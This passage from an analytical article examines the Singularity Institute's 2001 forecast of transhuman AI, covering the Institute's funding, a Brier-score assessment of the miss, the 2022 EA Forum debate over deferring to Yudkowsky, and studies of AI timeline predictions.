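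Yudkowsky had made part of that case in Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview from after the Institute changed its name. He told Horgan, a science journalist, that people can't use Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, to predict when AI will arrive because "AI is a software problem". The threshold he cared about was AI capable of strong self-improvement. He said nobody had a graph of progress towards it or knew where it lay, so nobody could know whether it was near or far. He added that people this uncertain should give a wide range of dates and shouldn't be sure that AI is a long way off.

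In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky divides the problem into three factors: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction. His own 1996 essay made this mistake by extrapolating only the hardware.

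Yudkowsky's first opponent in the dialogue is Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose dates he had used in 1997. He portrays Moravec as predicting in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky writes that Moravec was nearly right about the growth of computing power but wrong about AI. Some commenters objected that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, who had written in his book that human-level machines were about forty years away.

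Yudkowsky still makes the argument from the slowness of neurons that had helped him settle on 2008. In 2021 he uses it only to argue that a mind could run on less computing power than a brain uses. He doesn't derive a date from it, because it doesn't establish how long people will take to learn to build such a mind.

He also notes that people foresaw nuclear weapons and powered flight, but not that they would come in 1945 and 1903. In both cases, somebody predicted two years beforehand that success was fifty years away. He thinks "AGI eventually" is a safe prediction, but almost nobody can time a new technology until it is about two years off, and often not even then. By that standard, the Institute had no sound basis in 2001 for picking out 2008.

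His last reason for not naming particular years is that he considers it "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He has also avoided converting his intuitions into probabilities because he fears the numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions". This is hard to reconcile with his praise for the nineteen-year-old who named a year and so found out that he was wrong. By declining to name one now, he gives up the same chance to be corrected and leaves other people much less to check.

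## How others have judged the forecast

The forecast failed. Neither the Institute nor anyone else built a transhuman AI around 2008 or 2010, or at any other time up to the end of 2020. Critics and defenders agree on this, but disagree about how confident the forecast was, whether Yudkowsky's youth excuses it, and how much it should count against his judgement now.

AI has advanced a great deal since 2020. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in the time it would take a skilled person, for an AI to complete it half the time. For the best public models the figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it has risen steeply since. These models are large neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of data, whereas Yudkowsky planned to design a mind module by module. His expectation that AI would help to improve AI has held up better, since the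 companies that build these models also use them for coding and research.

### The funding condition

The forecast depended on funding. In his plan of January 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that $300,000 would fund a two-programmer organisation for three years. In about 2001, he wanted $100 million a year for a reasonable chance of finishing in 2005. The Institute's funding eventually exceeded $300,000 but never came near $100 million a year.

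The Institute had very little money in 2005, the first year in the forecast's range. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's analysis of the Institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009, shows that it entered that year with a balance of about $32,450. It was already paying Yudkowsky for AI research through grants, so one of the two programmers in the plan had at least some support.

Donations grew from 2006. According to Timelines, the drive in which Peter Thiel matched other people's gifts reached its $100,000 limit, so it raised about $200,000 in two months. In 2007 Thiel and two other donors together gave $323,000, more than the plan had asked for over three years. In February 2011 the Institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that its expenses were around $500,000 a year, which was one two-hundredth of the larger sum.

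The Institute's spending suggests that money was not the main obstacle, though if the forecast depended on funding of $100 million a year, a defender can say that the Institute never got the chance to prove itself. Reinhart found that it took in more than it spent every year except 2008. Its reserves would not have covered a year's costs, however, and in 2009 it reported the theft of $118,803, more than Yudkowsky had once wanted to get started. As its income grew, it paid for conferences, a fellowship programme and salaries, but apart from its grant to OpenCog, it did not use the money to start building a general AI. In 2011 it was still telling GiveWell about laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI team.

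By 2007 Yudkowsky had long since decided that he didn't know how to build the AI safely, so a large gift that year would not have revived the project the forecast described. Much larger gifts came later. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten donors who have each given at least $500,000, including anonymous cryptocurrency investors who gave in 2017, 2018 and 2021. By 2017 the organisation had turned to mathematical research.

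### What the miss costs a forecaster

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure how wrong a probability was. If someone gives an event probability p, the penalty is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The Institute gave no probability for 2005 to 2020, so scoring the forecast requires assuming one, and either 70% or 90% is reasonable. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the wording sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. Yudkowsky's message of October 2001 supports 90%, since he gave that probability to the same years, although he was writing about a Singularity brought about by anyone, not just the Institute.

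The table compares both readings with an imaginary sceptic who gave the Institute a 5% chance of success in those years. The last column is for a reader who trusted the Institute and the sceptic equally before updating on this one result.

| Probability given to 2005–2020 | Brier penalty | Chance given to what happened | Trust left in the Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 30% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 10% | About 10% |
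| 5% (the sceptic) | 0.0025 | 95% | – |

For the first row, the calculation is 30 ÷ (30 + 95). The miss should greatly reduce trust in the Institute under either reading, but considerably more under the 90% reading, because the actual outcome was only a third as probable under that reading.

A single miss can't show that someone is habitually overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals will miss about one time in ten, and their 70% intervals about three times in ten. To distinguish overconfidence from bad luck, we need a series of forecasts that nobody has picked for their results.

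The scores also treat the forecast as unconditional. If we instead read it as conditional on enough funding, and judge that the Institute never got that much, the forecast receives no penalty.

### The dispute of 2022

The longest argument about the forecast took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Yudkowsky had recently begun to say that AI with the wrong goals was almost certain to kill everyone, and Ben Garfinkel worried that newcomers were accepting this on Yudkowsky's authority. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely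 high.

The Institute's forecast is the second of his six examples and one of the two he considers fairly clear-cut. The other is Yudkowsky's belief, held until at least 1999, that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would lead to human extinction by default.

Garfinkel thinks the forecast shows overconfidence, because Yudkowsky expected AI too soon and also seems to have overrated his own technical ideas. As evidence of the latter, Garfinkel quotes the documentation for Flare, which says that "Flare is really good" and can solve problems that no other language realistically could. He also quotes a recruitment page, written by 2005, in which Yudkowsky says that his latest theory of AI may let the project manage with fewer people, provided they are brilliant.

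Garfinkel admits that he only skimmed one of the main technical papers and did not properly read another. He judged them largely by the lack of promising later work that built on them. That is a weak basis for a technical verdict, but Yudkowsky's own later opinion of his 2002 theory supports Garfinkel's conclusion. The second charge is the more serious, since Yudkowsky had moved his date to 2008 mainly because he believed he knew how to build the AI.

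Habryka disliked the essay and answered it point by point in the comments. He compared using such old material to criticising someone for a high-school essay, and gave examples of his own beliefs from school, including that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Yudkowsky, though, was 21 for most of 2001. Garfinkel replied that an offhand opinion picked up from other people is different from an unusual one that someone reaches after long thought and founds an organisation to act on. The difference is large in this case, because the Institute was a charity asking for donations and published the forecast on its website, so people could reasonably take it as a considered view.

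Habryka also pointed to the words "only a guess" and said that predicting in 2000 that AGI would arrive by 2020 "doesn't sound that crazy". He thought it might have happened if computing power had grown faster and more talented people had worked in the field. This is a fair defence of a forecast about the whole field, but a much weaker defence of a forecast that one very small organisation would succeed, probably by 2010.

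He objected to the selection of examples, saying he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel had labelled his own examples "cherry-picked" and conceded that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Garfinkel later explained that, some years earlier, he had read through old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked the examples that came to mind first, then realised he couldn't show they were representative. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often Yudkowsky is wrong. But the Institute's forecast was hardly an obscure remark, since it was about the project the organisation existed to carry out.

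The last disagreement was over whether Yudkowsky had acknowledged his mistakes. Garfinkel knew that Yudkowsky had disavowed all his early work, but thought that his writing about his mistakes dealt with why he had been slow to see the danger of AI. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his forecasting errors into account. Habryka said that Yudkowsky had disowned the old views dozens of times. Another commenter answered that disavowing a bad prediction doesn't remove it from someone's record. Habryka replied that if someone has visibly learned from a mistake, we should expect fewer mistakes of that kind from them.

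When a commenter asked where Yudkowsky had shown such learning about his predicted dates for AI, Habryka quoted the 2021 dialogue. The quoted passage answers the criticism of those dates, but not the criticism that Yudkowsky overrated his own technical ideas.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident but rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also said that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but thought that whether to trust Yudkowsky's probabilities was a separate question. He thought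 this question mattered more now that the community already took AI risk seriously and had to decide whether the danger was nearer 5% or 99%.

Ngo doubted that many decisions depend on how overconfident Yudkowsky is. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of something and should be 45% sure, the value of a grant changes by a factor of two, which is small beside the other uncertainties. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the differences were far bigger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. At that level, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of futures if the chance of doom is 50%.

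The 2001 forecast gives some support to both sides. Someone who began thinking seriously about smarter-than-human AI because of the Institute that year would have been early to an important subject, but would have regretted planning their savings or career around such AI arriving in 2008.

After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim. He had not really argued for how to weigh Yudkowsky's long experience against his failed predictions, and said he should either have done so or presented the essay as "some evidence" about reliability. He also wanted to add caveats to two later examples, and thought he might drop one of them. He withdrew nothing about the Institute's forecast. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential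 thinkers in public. He added that being first to an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of it, because overconfidence can make someone early.

### Other forecasts of the time

An earlier critic, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, treated the forecast less carefully. In 2007 he wrote that people tend to predict that a technology they long for will arrive just in time for them to live to see it. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. His list of predictions gave Yudkowsky's date as 2005, although the forecast's range ran to 2020.

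Kelly's version gave only 2005, the first year of a range that ran to 2020, and left out the years that the Institute thought most likely. This made the forecast look as if it had already failed when most of the range was still to come. Yudkowsky is also a poor example of the law. He was born in September 1979, according to Timelines, so he turned 26 in 2005 and 41 in 2020. He did not need to choose either date to live to see the Singularity.

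In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law using 257 predictions that the Singularity Institute had paid researchers to collect. The predictions went back to Alan Turing's in 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI or could be read as giving one. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the law, but they did find that people most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

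Predictions of human-level AI usually put it 15 to 25 years away, which for a forecast made in 2001 would mean 2016 to 2026. The end of the Institute's range, 19 years away, was therefore typical. The years it considered most likely were only seven to nine years away, about half the usual distance or less, and they were for an AI smarter than people, which is more demanding than human-level AI. Giving a typical date did not make a forecast reliable either, because Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions whose dates had not yet passed looked much like those that had already failed.
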